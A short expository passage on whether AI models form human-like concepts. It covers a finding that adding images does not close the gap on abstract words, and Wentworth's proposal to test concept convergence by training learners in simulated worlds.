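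Adding images may not be enough to make models' concepts more human. Chlapanis and colleagues found that processing images as well as text did not close the gap between models and people on abstract words. Such models still learn from a great deal of human text, and a photograph conveys little about what fear or pride feels like.

Removing human data altogether is harder. Wentworth proposed training different kinds of learner in simulated worlds whose useful summaries are known in advance, then checking whether the learners find them. Such an experiment could show whether learners converge without human text or photographs. It could show that they converge on human concepts only if the simulation contained things that people have concepts for and its designers avoided building those concepts into it.
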